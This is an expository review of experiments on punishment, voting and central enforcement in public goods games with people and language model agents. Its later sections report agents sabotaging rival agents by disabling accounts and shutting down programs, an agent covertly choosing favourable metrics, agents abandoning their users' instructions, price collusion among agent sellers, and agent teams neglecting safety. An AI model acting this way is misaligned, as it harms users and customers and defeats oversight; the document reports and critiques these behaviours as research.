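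In a 2009 experiment by Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, group members could form a coalition that automatically punished any of its own members who contributed less than all their tokens. A coalition may include only part of the group, so people can free ride by staying out of it. Suppose four people have 20 tokens each, and each token contributed pays 0.4 tokens to everyone in the group. If three people join and contribute everything, each of them earns 24 tokens, more than the 20 they would earn if nobody contributed. The outsider earns 44 but would earn only 32 by joining, so each person wants a coalition to exist but would rather stay outside it. This problem does not arise in the experiments on moving, because people outside an institution have no share in its pot.

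### Separating the rule from having chosen it

Groups that vote for punishment contain more people who wanted it, and those people might have cooperated more even if the same rule had been imposed on them. Comparing these groups with groups that had punishment imposed therefore does not show that voting itself affects cooperation. *Institutions and Behavior* (Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman, 2010) reports an experiment designed to separate the effect of voting from the effect of who is in the group.

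In the experiment, 276 students in groups of four played in pairs, with a new random partner from the group each round. Two players who cooperated earned 50 points each, and two who defected earned 40 each. If only one defected, the defector earned 60 and the other 10. After ten rounds, each group voted on a fine that would reduce the lone defector's 60 points to 48.

With the fine, cooperating is the better choice only for a player who expects it in return. If p is the probability that the partner cooperates, cooperation pays when

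$$50p + 10(1-p) > 48p + 40(1-p)$$

which requires p to be above 30/32, or about 94%. The fine therefore makes full cooperation stable, but only if members are almost certain that the others will cooperate too.

Everybody voted, and a computer then randomly determined whether each group's vote would count. If the vote did not count, the computer also randomly determined whether the group would face the fine. Members learned whether their vote had counted and which rule they would play under. The researchers could compare people who had voted the same way and faced the same rule, but differed in whether their group had chosen the rule or the computer had randomly selected it. The table gives the percentage who cooperated in the first round after the vote.

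| How the person voted | Group chose the fine | Computer imposed the fine | Group rejected the fine | Computer imposed no fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the fine | 82 | 58 | 24 | 24 |
| Against the fine | 41 | 42 | 15 | 4 |
| Everyone | 72 | 50 | 18 | 15 |

Among people who voted for the fine, cooperation was 24 points higher when the group had chosen it. The group's choice made no difference at first to people who voted against the fine, but their cooperation rose for a few later rounds, perhaps partly because they kept meeting supporters who cooperated.

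Cooperation was 55 points higher in groups that chose the fine than in groups that rejected it. Dal Bó and colleagues attribute 8% of this gap to selection, since groups that chose the fine contained more of its supporters, and 66% to the fine itself, which raised cooperation even when the computer imposed it. They attribute the remaining 26% to having chosen the fine. When they used only groups with tied votes, which should be alike on average, the effect of choosing was also positive but generally not significant. Only 23 groups had tied votes, and 11 of those played with the fine.

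This method requires everyone to vote, including people whose votes will not count. *The Democracy Effect* offers a simpler one. Take the cooperation rates of supporters and opponents in groups that chose the rule, and weight them by the share of each in the whole population:

$$\text{adjusted rate} = (\text{share for} \times \text{rate for}) + (\text{share against} \times \text{rate against})$$

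In the data used for this calculation, 53% of people voted for the fine. In groups that had chosen it, 80% of supporters and 40% of opponents cooperated. Weighting these rates by the overall vote shares gives an adjusted cooperation rate of 61%, compared with 48% under an imposed fine. Choosing the fine therefore added about 13 points. Comparing the groups directly gives 22 points, which overstates the effect.

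The adjustment works only if members of the same group are no more alike than members of different groups. In simulations where members of the same group were more alike and choosing had no effect, the adjustment found a significant effect about 15% of the time instead of 5%. Groups of language model agents would have this problem if each group ran on a different model, so an experimenter should prefer the original method of overriding votes at random.

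### Moving combined with agreement on a norm

People in the experiments on moving could choose an institution with punishment, but had no way to agree on what deserved it. Fehr and Williams added a way to agree. Populations of up to 12 played five rounds without punishment, then spent 20 rounds choosing among four institutions. The first had no punishment, and the second had ordinary peer punishment. The third also had peer punishment, but first asked members how much each participant should contribute and showed them the average answer. The fourth asked the same question, but only an elected member could punish. The multiplier on contributions was 1.5, and each punishment token removed three tokens from its target.

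From the third round on, more than 80% of participants chose one of the two institutions that asked about the norm. Contributions there started at about 90% of the endowment and soon approached 100%. Peer punishment with a stated norm also avoided most of the early losses seen in the seven-laboratory replication. It was slightly more efficient than no punishment in the first round, though the difference was only marginally significant, and clearly more efficient from the fourth round on.

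In the peer-punishment institution with a stated norm, members punished 96% of contributions below the group's average, but such contributions were rare. The question alone would probably have achieved little, because in a separate experiment by Fehr and Schurtenberger it did not affect contributions when members could not punish.

Almost nobody in Fehr and Williams's main experiment chose ordinary peer punishment. They conclude that people reject it, but the experiment also offered peer punishment with a question that let members state a norm, so there was little reason to pick the plain version. When they removed the question from every institution, about 30% of participants still ended up with peer punishment. The question did help, since contributions and efficiency under peer punishment were significantly lower without it over the first 12 rounds.

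Agreement on a norm did not stop people from punishing cooperators. Under peer punishment, members who contributed the average or more were still punished about 8% of the time when people chose their institution, compared with about 9% when the experimenters assigned it. Letting people choose therefore does little to reduce antisocial punishment, at least in a population where it is already fairly rare.

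### What choice adds to the sanction

Choice can help by bringing cooperative people together. In Fehr and Williams's experiment, people who started in either institution with a stated norm had contributed more in the five practice rounds than those who started without punishment. They also set a demanding norm. In the first five rounds, more than 80% of members of the stated-norm institution with peer punishment asked for contributions of at least 18 tokens. People who joined later therefore found an institution where almost everyone already contributed.

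To measure how much this mattered, Fehr and Williams assigned a second set of people to the same sequence of moves, so that each institution had the same number of members in each round but nobody had chosen to be there. Only about 30% of those assigned to peer punishment asked for at least 18 tokens, and contributions and efficiency were lower in the early rounds. After round 12, the two sets were indistinguishable.

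Fehr and Williams attribute the faster start to sorting. Their comparison cannot fully establish this, because the assigned people were less cooperative on average at the start of an institution and also had not chosen its rules. The results of Dal Bó and colleagues suggest that not having chosen the rules could matter by itself. Sorting also cannot directly explain high contributions late in the game, when nearly everyone has moved to the same kind of institution, although the norm set by the first arrivals may last.

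An explicit norm may provide much of the benefit of sorting. Fehr and Williams report that, in a 2014 experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, people assigned to peer punishment without a stated norm never contributed more than 60% of their endowment. The assigned people in Fehr and Williams's own experiment eventually contributed almost everything. The two experiments differ in other ways, but a designer who cannot let members move should at least ask them what everyone ought to contribute.

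People's choice of institution also depends on what they know about each one, and having both available can help them learn. In the 2006 experiment, people learned that sanctions were beneficial by watching both institutions for several rounds. Gürerk later showed new participants the results of earlier populations before they chose between punishment and no sanctions. Participants who saw these results were less reluctant to join the punishment institution, reached full cooperation sooner and lost less to punishment. A designer can show members earlier results whether or not they can choose their institution.

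Members also learn from a vote how many of the others support the rule. Dal Bó and colleagues ran further sessions with 148 students to test whether this information explained the effect of choosing. Some groups had the fine imposed on them but learned that at least two of their four members had voted for it. Supporters in these groups cooperated 62.5% of the time, compared with 82% in groups that had chosen the fine. The researchers estimate that information accounts for only about a fifth of the effect.

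Legitimacy may explain the rest: people may follow a rule more readily because their group adopted it. If so, it seems to work mainly through what members expect of one another. *The Democracy Effect* tested this with 216 students who added up numbers for either a flat fee or a payment per correct answer. Nobody's pay depended on anyone else's work. People whose group had voted for payment per answer solved 6.8 more problems than people who had it imposed, but after the adjustment for selection the difference fell to 3.5 and was not statistically significant. A moderate effect is still possible, but the result fits the idea that choosing a rule matters most when members need to trust that others will follow it.

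Members may still choose badly. In the 2010 experiment, 47% voted against a fine that made full cooperation stable and cost nothing unless somebody defected alone. People with higher mathematics scores were more likely to vote for it, and Dal Bó, reviewing such experiments, also reports that support for efficient rules may depend on understanding the game. The fine itself raised cooperation far more than the act of choosing it did, so a designer who already knows which institution works should not give it up to hold a vote. If the designer doesn't know and members will stay together for dozens of rounds, letting them move between institutions is a reasonable way to find out, provided they can see how each one is doing.

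## Letting language model agents choose their institution

In the human migration experiments, people moved into the sanctioning institution over several rounds, as they saw its members begin to earn more than everyone else. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave language model agents the same choice. Agents running on some models joined the sanctioning institution almost every time, but agents hardly ever switched institutions, and the sanctions may have had little effect on how much these agents contributed.

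### The migration game with seven agents

The game followed the original version played by people, but with seven players instead of 12 and 15 rounds instead of 30. All agents in a population ran on the same model. Four of the nine settings used models that answer directly. The other five used reasoning models: o1-mini, o1-preview, and o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort.

The table lists the settings by average contribution. Free riding again means contributing 5 tokens or fewer. The last column gives normalized efficiency, calculated from average earnings.

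| Model | Joined sanctions | Contribution (of 20) | Free riding | Punishments per reward | Normalized efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.9% | 14.9 | 0% | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.5% | 14.3 | 0% | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| o3-mini, high | 70.5% | 12.6 | 29.5% | 0.88 | −0.25 |
| o3-mini, medium | 100% | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 | 0.12 |
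| o3-mini, low | 42.9% | 9.3 | 7.2% | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| o1-preview | 47.6% | 9.2 | 51.4% | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| o1-mini | 28.0% | 5.4 | 69.3% | 0.60 | −0.01 |

The Llama agents look most like people at the end of the human experiment. They contributed 18.7 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 that the paper gives for people. The human figure is too high to include the early free riders in the sanction-free institution, so it probably covers only the sanctioning one. But most people avoided sanctions at first, whereas the Llama agents chose the sanctioning institution in 523 of 525 decisions. The agents cannot have learned the benefits of sanctions by watching both institutions, because the sanction-free one was almost always empty.

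Over the 15 rounds, agents running on the four direct models reached high contributions and sustained them. Contributions by o1-mini agents declined until they collapsed. At low and medium reasoning effort, o3-mini agents stuck to a fixed contribution, often 10 tokens, but at high effort they switched between very high and very low contributions, as o1-preview agents did.

Agents can join the sanctioning institution without cooperating much. At medium reasoning effort, o3-mini agents always joined but contributed only 11.1 tokens. Those contributions should have raised their earnings from 40 to 46.6 tokens per round, but they earned 41.5, so punishment removed more than three quarters of the gain.

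Agents that contributed more did not always earn more. Llama agents contributed five tokens more than GPT-4o agents, but GPT-4o agents earned the most because they hardly punished anyone. GPT-4o-mini agents made the second-highest contributions but earned less than agents running on o1-preview or o3-mini at low effort. This is an exception to the paper's conclusion that direct models consistently earned more than reasoning models.

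### Rewards instead of punishment

People in the 2006 experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward, whereas rewards outnumbered punishments in all nine agent settings. Some of this difference arose because agents running on the direct models had few free riders to punish. That cannot explain all of the difference, because o1-mini agents also rewarded more than they punished, even though 69% of their contributions counted as free riding.

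Judging by their earnings, the Llama agents gave rewards freely. Their contributions alone would have earned them 51.2 tokens per round, 4.4 more than they actually earned, which implies that each agent used about 1.1 tokens to punish others. If the ratio of 0.06 is measured in tokens, each agent also gave away roughly 18 of its 20 tokens as rewards. Such rewards give agents a reason to contribute only if contributors receive more of them than other agents do.

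This matters when a persistent free rider joins. Suppose six agents in the sanctioning institution contribute everything and a seventh always contributes nothing. Including the second 20 tokens, the free rider earns 67.4 tokens per round and the others earn 47.4, compared with 52 each under full cooperation. Six punishment tokens would reduce the free rider's earnings to 49.4. Rewards cannot reduce those earnings, and the contributors cannot escape by moving because neither institution can refuse a member.

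Rewards could still influence a free rider that wants more tokens. If each of the other six members gave 2.6 tokens to every contributor and none to free riders, a contributor's rewards would slightly exceed the 15.4 tokens it could gain by free riding. But members would have to pay these rewards every round, whereas a threat of punishment costs them nothing while everyone obeys it. Each member would also earn more by leaving the payments to others.

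Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues never added an outside free rider to a group of cooperative agents, so their experiment does not show whether the Llama agents would start punishing one. Evidence from other games suggests they might not. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 14.3% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 22.2% after its opponent had defected, so an opponent could get more cooperation from it by defecting.

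Those rates are also far below the 94% of its endowment that the same model contributed in the migration game. The difference in wording may account for part of the gap, because Affonso labelled the options with arbitrary letters, while the migration prompts describe contributing to a project. Whatever the cause, a designer cannot treat cooperativeness as a fixed property of this model.

An experimenter could test this directly by replacing one of the seven agents with a simple program that always contributes nothing, then recording whether the other six punish it and whether their own contributions fall.

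### What the design leaves open

The experiment has few independent observations. Most settings had five runs, but o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort had one each because of the cost. A run with o1-preview cost $55, compared with 28 cents for Llama. All the runs took place between January and March 2025, and developers have since replaced the models several times.

Using seven copies of one model also makes agreement easy. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents running on the same model gave their separate branches of a shared codebase the same name. A nearly unanimous choice of institution may likewise reflect a tendency the copies share, not seven independent judgments. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) reports that models cooperate more with similar models in a set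 of games, including a five-round public goods game. A mixed population could therefore cooperate less than these results suggest.

The paper also leaves unclear whether agents had a financial reason to join the sanctioning institution. In the human game, members of both institutions received the second 20 tokens, but the paper's description of the agent game gives them only to members of the sanctioning institution. Under that rule, o1-mini agents could have averaged at most 28.8 tokens per round, but they earned 39.8. A sample record in the appendix also shows a sanction-free member with 20 tokens from the second stage, so the program evidently gave them to members of both institutions.

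It is less clear what the agents expected. In one robustness check, the researchers used an alternative prompt that promises the extra tokens only to agents that join the sanctioning group. An agent that believed this would have had good reason to join for the bonus alone, since it is 20 tokens and full cooperation adds only 12. Records of other agents' earnings could have corrected the mistake, but only after the first round.

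The largest gap is that the study has no comparison without sanctions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues varied the game's parameters in single runs, and Llama's contributions barely changed. It contributed 93.5% of its endowment in the original game, 94.0% when a punishment token removed one token instead of three, and 93.7% when the multiplier fell from 1.6 to 1.2. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the finding is robust, but the results would also look like this if sanctions had no effect on Llama.

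Two other findings support the second interpretation. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B cooperated almost 100% of the time in a public goods game, whether its record included 80 earlier rounds or none. In the migration game, one Llama agent explained that contributing 20 tokens would "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". This is wrong because in a group of seven, each contributed token returns only 0.23 tokens to the contributor. Agents in the cooperative populations cited maximizing their payoff in 84.5% of their explanations for contributing. Some of their cooperation may therefore rest on an error that a better reasoner would not make.

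### Does reasoning lower cooperation?

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models often fail to sustain cooperation. Li and Shirado found the same pattern in all five pairs of models in a one-round public goods game.

The results of the migration game can be interpreted more hopefully. In the three settings with substantial free riding, the rate of free riding closely matches the rate at which agents chose to stay out of the sanctioning institution: 29.5% and 29.5% for o3-mini at high effort, 51.4% and 52.4% for o1-preview, and 69.3% and 72.0% for o1-mini. The simplest explanation is that these agents free rode when they were outside the institution, where nobody could punish them, and contributed when they were inside it. If all their contributions came from members of the sanctioning institution, those members gave between 17.8 and 19.4 tokens each, about as much as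 people did.

On this reading, the main obstacle was that reasoning agents did not join the sanctioning institution, and a designer might get high contributions by imposing it on them. One o1-mini agent explained that it contributed nothing because the sanction-free institution had no way to enforce cooperation. But agents inclined to contribute in a given round may also have been more inclined to join, a selection problem that also complicates the human experiments. Assigning agents to institutions at random would separate the two explanations.

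Higher contributions would not guarantee higher earnings. Full cooperation can add only 12 tokens per member per round, and punishment cost members of the sanctioning institution about 4 tokens each per round with o1-preview, 12 with o1-mini and 15 with o3-mini at high effort.

Comparing different models is also a poor way to isolate the effect of reasoning, because developers train them differently in many other ways. *The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games* found that Qwen2.5-7B free rode where Llama3-8B cooperated, and attributed this to Qwen's stronger reasoning, but the two models come from different companies. Within a single model, more reasoning can accompany more cooperation. Average contributions by o3-mini agents rose from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens as reasoning effort increased, although the last figure comes from one run.

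Affonso's much larger comparison found that the developer predicts cooperation better than reasoning capability, model size or generation does. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 39% of the time with or without extended reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without it and 26.5% with it. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. The first two are not reasoning models. Among Google's Flash models, cooperation rose from 8.3% to 56.8%.

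Affonso found that GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time. This contrast is less reliable because the most capable models played only against scripted opponents, once per setting, while the cheaper ones also played against each other. But Gemini 3 Flash faced the same opponents as GPT-5 Nano and cooperated 56.8% of the time, so differences between developers remain large.

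Newer experiments suggest that reasoning makes agents follow incentives more closely, which can raise or lower cooperation. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) told agents how similar their partner was to them and varied the reasoning effort of one Gemini model. The paper's formal model predicts that an agent should switch from defecting to cooperating when similarity reaches 50%. The agents switched sharply at that threshold when reasoning effort was high and more gradually when it was low.

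*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found that reasoning models tended to give more weight to their partner's strategy than non-reasoning models did. In a game where cooperating is always best for the individual, only the reasoning models, from the Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 families, cooperated every time.

This would explain why reasoning models free ride in a one-round game but differ much less from other models in repeated ones. It does not explain every failure, though. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) found that some models deliberately withheld help even in tasks where they lost nothing by helping. GPT-4.1-mini rarely wrote about withholding anything, and performed poorly because it handled the task badly.

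An agent that follows incentives closely may also stop cooperating when those incentives disappear. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth, when its partner could no longer respond. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth round. A designer using agents like Gemini 3 Pro should either hide which round is last or let members impose sanctions after it.

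### Agents that write their own laws

Choosing between two ready-made institutions is a narrow form of self-government. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which agents manage a shared resource, such as a fishing lake, a pasture or the right to pollute. Even a selfish agent has some reason to limit its catch, because an overfished lake never recovers.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let five agents write laws for such a lake as short computer programs. After each round of fishing, the agents discuss the situation and propose laws. A checker runs each proposal on a copy of the game and shows the agents what the law would do. If a majority approves a law, it applies in every later round. Laws can limit catches, fine members, move resources between them or remove them from the group.

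The fish left after each harvest double in number, up to the lake's capacity, so a full lake can supply half its capacity every round. Each agent needs seven units per round and starves once it has used up its savings. In three environments, Rehm compared groups that could pass laws with groups that could only talk. Each figure below is the share of 40 runs (five for each of eight models) that lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving.

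| Environment | Sustainable catch per round | Catch five agents need | Survival without laws | Survival with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Declining | Falls to 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Scarce | Falls to 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

Laws seem to have helped when there were enough fish for everyone, but the gain is not statistically significant after correcting for Rehm's six comparisons (p = 0.21). When fish were scarce, laws made almost no difference.

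The agents often proposed laws that would have left fewer members to feed, but voted nearly all of these laws down. Across the three environments, 17% of proposals would have removed a member named in the preview. Only 1.6% of those passed, compared with 35% of proposals to limit catches.

The vote depended heavily on how the ballot presented the removal. Rehm put altered versions of one such law to all eight models. Agents approved it on 8% of ballots when the preview named the member who would be removed at once, and on 55% when the removal would take effect only in a later round. Two thirds of the agents voting on the delayed version mentioned the removal in their explanations, so most had noticed it. Although this test used only one law, the difference is large enough that experimenters should treat the ballot's wording as part of the institution.

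Extended reasoning raised survival in the scarce environment from 2.5% to 27.5%, and agents passed 10.6 laws per run instead of 3.7. This is further evidence against the view that reasoning generally undermines cooperation. However, groups removed members in all 11 successful runs, and Rehm does not count removed members as starving. Starting the group with a shared reserve of 100 units also raised survival to 27.5%, and ten of the 11 successful groups kept all five members. A designer who can provide such a reserve may therefore not have to decide whom to exclude.

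None of these comparisons shows whether agents follow a law more readily because they chose it. Rehm compared groups with and without lawmaking, and the program enforced the laws whether or not the agents agreed with them. Overriding some votes at random, as experiments with people have done, could test this in agents too, if they were free to break the law and risk a fine.

### Agents that elect a leader

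*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) added elections to GovSim. In groups of 8 or 20, four agents stand as candidates, with assigned characters that range from altruistic to competitive. Each candidate proposes a plan, the other agents vote, and the winner's plan guides the group's discussion for that cycle. Each agent still decides privately how much to harvest, and the leader cannot fine anyone.

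Across three models, groups with elected leaders harvested 55.4% more in total and lasted 128.6% longer than groups without leaders. They harvested 16.7% more and lasted 35.5% longer than groups under a fixed leader.

Some of the gain over leaderless groups may come from the candidates' own restraint, because elected groups included altruistic candidates who took very little, while leaderless groups contained only neutral agents. In one set of GPT-4o runs, 90% of groups survived when most candidates were altruistic or prosocial (caring about the group's harvest as well as their own), compared with 50% of the other elected groups. No leaderless group survived, so the candidates' restraint probably does not explain the whole gain.

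In the same runs, total harvests averaged 179 units under elected leaders, compared with 221 under a fixed prosocial leader and 101 under a fixed competitive one. Voters usually avoided competitive candidates, so an election protects a group from a bad leader when the designer cannot tell the candidates apart. A designer who can identify a prosocial agent does better by appointing it. To measure what voting itself adds, an experimenter could keep the same four candidates and choose the leader by lottery in half of the runs.

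### Rules that agents invent for themselves

Agents sometimes create an institution without being asked. Anthropic had three agents running on the same model each convert the same program into a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The agents began to sabotage each other's work, for example by disabling accounts and writing scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs.

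Anthropic ran this conflict 120 times with each of several Claude models. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled.

In several of the Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to hold a tournament and keep the version that performed best. In the tournament Anthropic describes, the agent whose assigned language was Rust looked for performance measures that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust. In its reasoning, it warned itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the other two agents accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions.

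The tournament worked for the agents, since it ended a destructive conflict and the losers kept their word, but it failed two of the three users, whose agents bargained away the task without asking them. The same problem appeared in Anthropic's pricing experiments, where competing sellers with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. A measure based only on the agents' earnings would count that agreement as cooperation, although it came at customers' expense. A designer who lets agents make their own rules should therefore measure how the outcomes affect the people they serve, and require those people's approval before the agents settle a conflict between their instructions.

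## Giving enforcement to a central authority

Under peer punishment, each member decides whom to punish and how hard. Under a central authority, a single enforcer decides, and it can fine each offender just enough to cancel the gain from free riding. But someone has to fund the enforcer even when nobody offends, and every member depends on its honesty.

### Getting people to pay for an enforcer

In 1986, Toshio Yamagishi ran an early experiment in which people could pay into a fund for punishing low contributors. This arrangement is called pool punishment. Second-order free riders, who contribute to the common project but not to the fund, can undermine it.

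*The evolution of sanctioning institutions* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2015) describes a 2010 model by Karl Sigmund and colleagues that predicts when a shared fund for an enforcer survives. In the model, people copy whoever earns more and can stay out of the game. If the enforcer fines only those who contribute nothing to the project, members stop paying into the fund, and peer punishment prevails most of the time. If the enforcer also fines members who skip the fund, punishment through the fund (pool punishment) takes over and is very stable. But it is less efficient than successful peer punishment, because members pay for the enforcer whether or not anyone offends.

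Zhang and colleagues tested this prediction on 238 students in Vienna, in 18 groups that played 50 rounds each. In every round, students chose between a game without punishment, one with peer punishment and one with pool punishment, or sat out for a small fixed payment. In all three games, a player could give up 1 unit, and the other players in that game shared 3 units. Contributors got no share of their own contribution, which made free riding more tempting than in a public goods game.

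Players in the peer game could pay 0.5 units to take 1 unit from a free rider. In the pool game, players could pay 0.5 units into a fund before knowing whether anyone would free ride, and each payment added 1 unit to every offender's fine. The enforcer fined only free riders in nine groups, and in the other nine it also fined contributors who had not paid into the fund.

Suppose ten people choose the pool game and all make both payments. Each receives 3 units from the others, contributes 1 and pays 0.5 into the fund, for a net gain of 1.5 units. Someone who skips the fund saves 0.5 units. If the enforcer fines only free riders, skipping the fund brings no fine, so everyone has a reason to do it, and soon no fund remains to deter free riding. If the enforcer also fines those who skip the fund, a person who skips it alone is fined 9 units, because the other nine have paid.

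| | Enforcer fines free riders only | Enforcer also fines those who skip the fund |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that settled on pool punishment | 0 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Groups that settled on peer punishment | 3 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Students choosing pool punishment, round 1 | 31% | 36% |
| Students choosing pool punishment, round 50 | 19% | 63% |
| Decisions to contribute, all rounds | 48.9% | 88.2% |

Players in the pool game paid into the fund in only 54 of 1,149 decisions when there was no fine for skipping it, but in 3,155 of 3,174 when there was.

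Peer punishment remained more popular than the model predicted. Even where the enforcer fined those who skipped the fund, a third of students still chose peer punishment in the last round, and average earnings in the two games were almost equal. Players in the peer game chose to punish in only 9% of decisions, but this kept free riding down to 16%. The few punishers earned 3.78 units per round, compared with 4.77 for contributors who did not punish.

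The design favoured peer punishment by removing its usual failures. Only contributors could punish, they could punish only free riders, and nobody could retaliate. It also favoured pool punishment, because the enforcer could not be corrupt. The experiment therefore compares ideal versions of both and provides little evidence about which fails more badly in practice.

A 2012 experiment by Arne Traulsen, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski supports the main finding. When they extended punishment to people who had not paid for punishment, pool punishment became much more common, while peer punishment hardly changed.

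The designer of an agent population can avoid this problem by deducting a fee from every agent's earnings, so that none can skip paying into the fund. In the agent experiments below, members never fund the enforcer, so the experiments test whether central enforcement works but not whether agents would pay for it. A fair comparison of their results with peer punishment would first subtract the enforcer's running costs.

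### Giving the job to one member

Team members can neglect safety the way group members neglect punishment, by leaving it to someone else. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in teams of Claude agents in which one project manager divided a programming task among eight coders.

In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up. Programs written by a team caught fewer cases than programs written by a single agent using the same model. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

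Having agents review one another's work did not close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped somewhat for two of the models. Naming one coder as safety lead worked better, raising the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points over an ordinary team across all five models. The gain was 32 points when the manager also wrote a document setting out the safety requirements.

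In another version, coders had to report safety concerns to the project manager, who decided what to do, but centralizing responsibility in this way did not close the gap either. The safety lead had to check the finished program and could change anyone's files, whereas the manager depended on coders to notice a problem first. Agents in ordinary teams were less likely than those in teams with a safety lead to test the whole program, notice harmful results and try to fix them. Differences in these three behaviours statistically account for about three quarters of the safety lead's benefit.

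A safety lead alone gave uneven results with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1, and also in a second task, building a news recommender. Combining the lead with the safety document was the most reliable, but in the second task Opus 4.6 teams with both still scored 8 points below a single agent. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models. None of their agents gained anything by neglecting safety, and the lead repaired faults without punishing anyone. The results are a reason to make one agent responsible for enforcement, but they do not show that fines from that agent would deter a free rider.

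*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gave one agent, the manager, the power to fine. Five agents played a public goods game for 20 rounds with an endowment of 20 tokens and a multiplier of 1.6. The manager saw everyone's contributions and could spend up to 10 tokens on punishment and 10 on reward. Each token lowered or raised the target's earnings by three.

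Agents running on Grok 3 contributed something in 16% of decisions without a manager and in 100% with one. This is the most striking result but the least informative about the manager's effect, because agents with a manager could also talk to each other, and talk alone raised the figure to 95%.

The comparison is fairer in groups that mixed five models, because their agents could talk whether or not they had a manager. With an elected manager, agents contributed in 99% to 100% of decisions. Without one, they contributed in 80.5% to 90% of decisions in the five groups that included Qwen Plus, the most persistent free rider. In the one group that did not include it, the rate was 99.5%. A manager seems to help most when some members would otherwise free ride.

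This evidence is weak. Seyedin and colleagues ran each mixed group without a manager only twice, and they counted a contribution of a single token as cooperation. Managers could also give rewards, so fines may not explain the whole gain. Central enforcement looks better here than peer punishment did in Teo's experiment, where it slightly lowered contributions, but neither experiment tested both.

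### A regulator outside the group

An enforcer can be an ordinary program rather than a member of the population or another agent. In *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), such a program regulates two firms, each run by a language model agent. In every round, the firms decide how much of two goods to produce, and the price of each good falls as total output rises. The firms can collude without communicating if each specialises in one good and leaves the other to its rival. Here the institution has to break up cooperation between the agents, because their collusion raises prices for customers.

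The researchers ran each of three conditions 90 times. In one, nothing restrained the firms. In another, the prompt contained a written ban on collusion. In the third, the regulator watched the firms' output for signs that they had divided the market. It first warned an offending firm, then fined it 35%, 75% and finally 100% of its profit for the round, with a minimum fine of $200. It could also suspend a firm that persisted. Firms that stopped dividing the market could earn credits that reduced their fines.

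| | No restraint | Written ban | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The regulator reduced collusion for all three models tested (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and for every pairing of them. The written ban had no reliable effect, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more under the ban than without it.

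Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues chose escalating fines because of a simple condition for deterrence. If p is the probability that the regulator punishes an offence and S is the loss from the punishment, an agent that cares only about profit has no reason to offend when

$$p \times S \geq \text{gain from the offence}$$

Suppose that dividing the market raises a firm's profit from $600 to $800 per round. A 35% fine takes $280 of the $800, so it deters the firm only if the chance of punishment is at least 71%. With a 75% fine, which takes $600, the chance must be at least 33%, and with a 100% fine it must be at least 25%. Escalating fines therefore let a regulator start with a lower fine and still deter firms it does not always catch.

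The threat of penalties alone did not make the firms comply, and the regulator issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions across 81 of the 90 runs. It also sent both firms a notice every round with their current status, the possible penalties and advice on how to recover. Firms under the written ban got no such feedback, so the notices may explain part of the improvement. Testing notices without fines would show how much.

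It is also unclear how much customers gained. The regulator looked for concentrated markets and specialised firms, which are also what the collusion score measures. A firm could therefore satisfy the regulator and lower its score by producing a little more of its second good. Total profit fell by 16%, which suggests that the firms competed harder, but fines may account for some of the fall.

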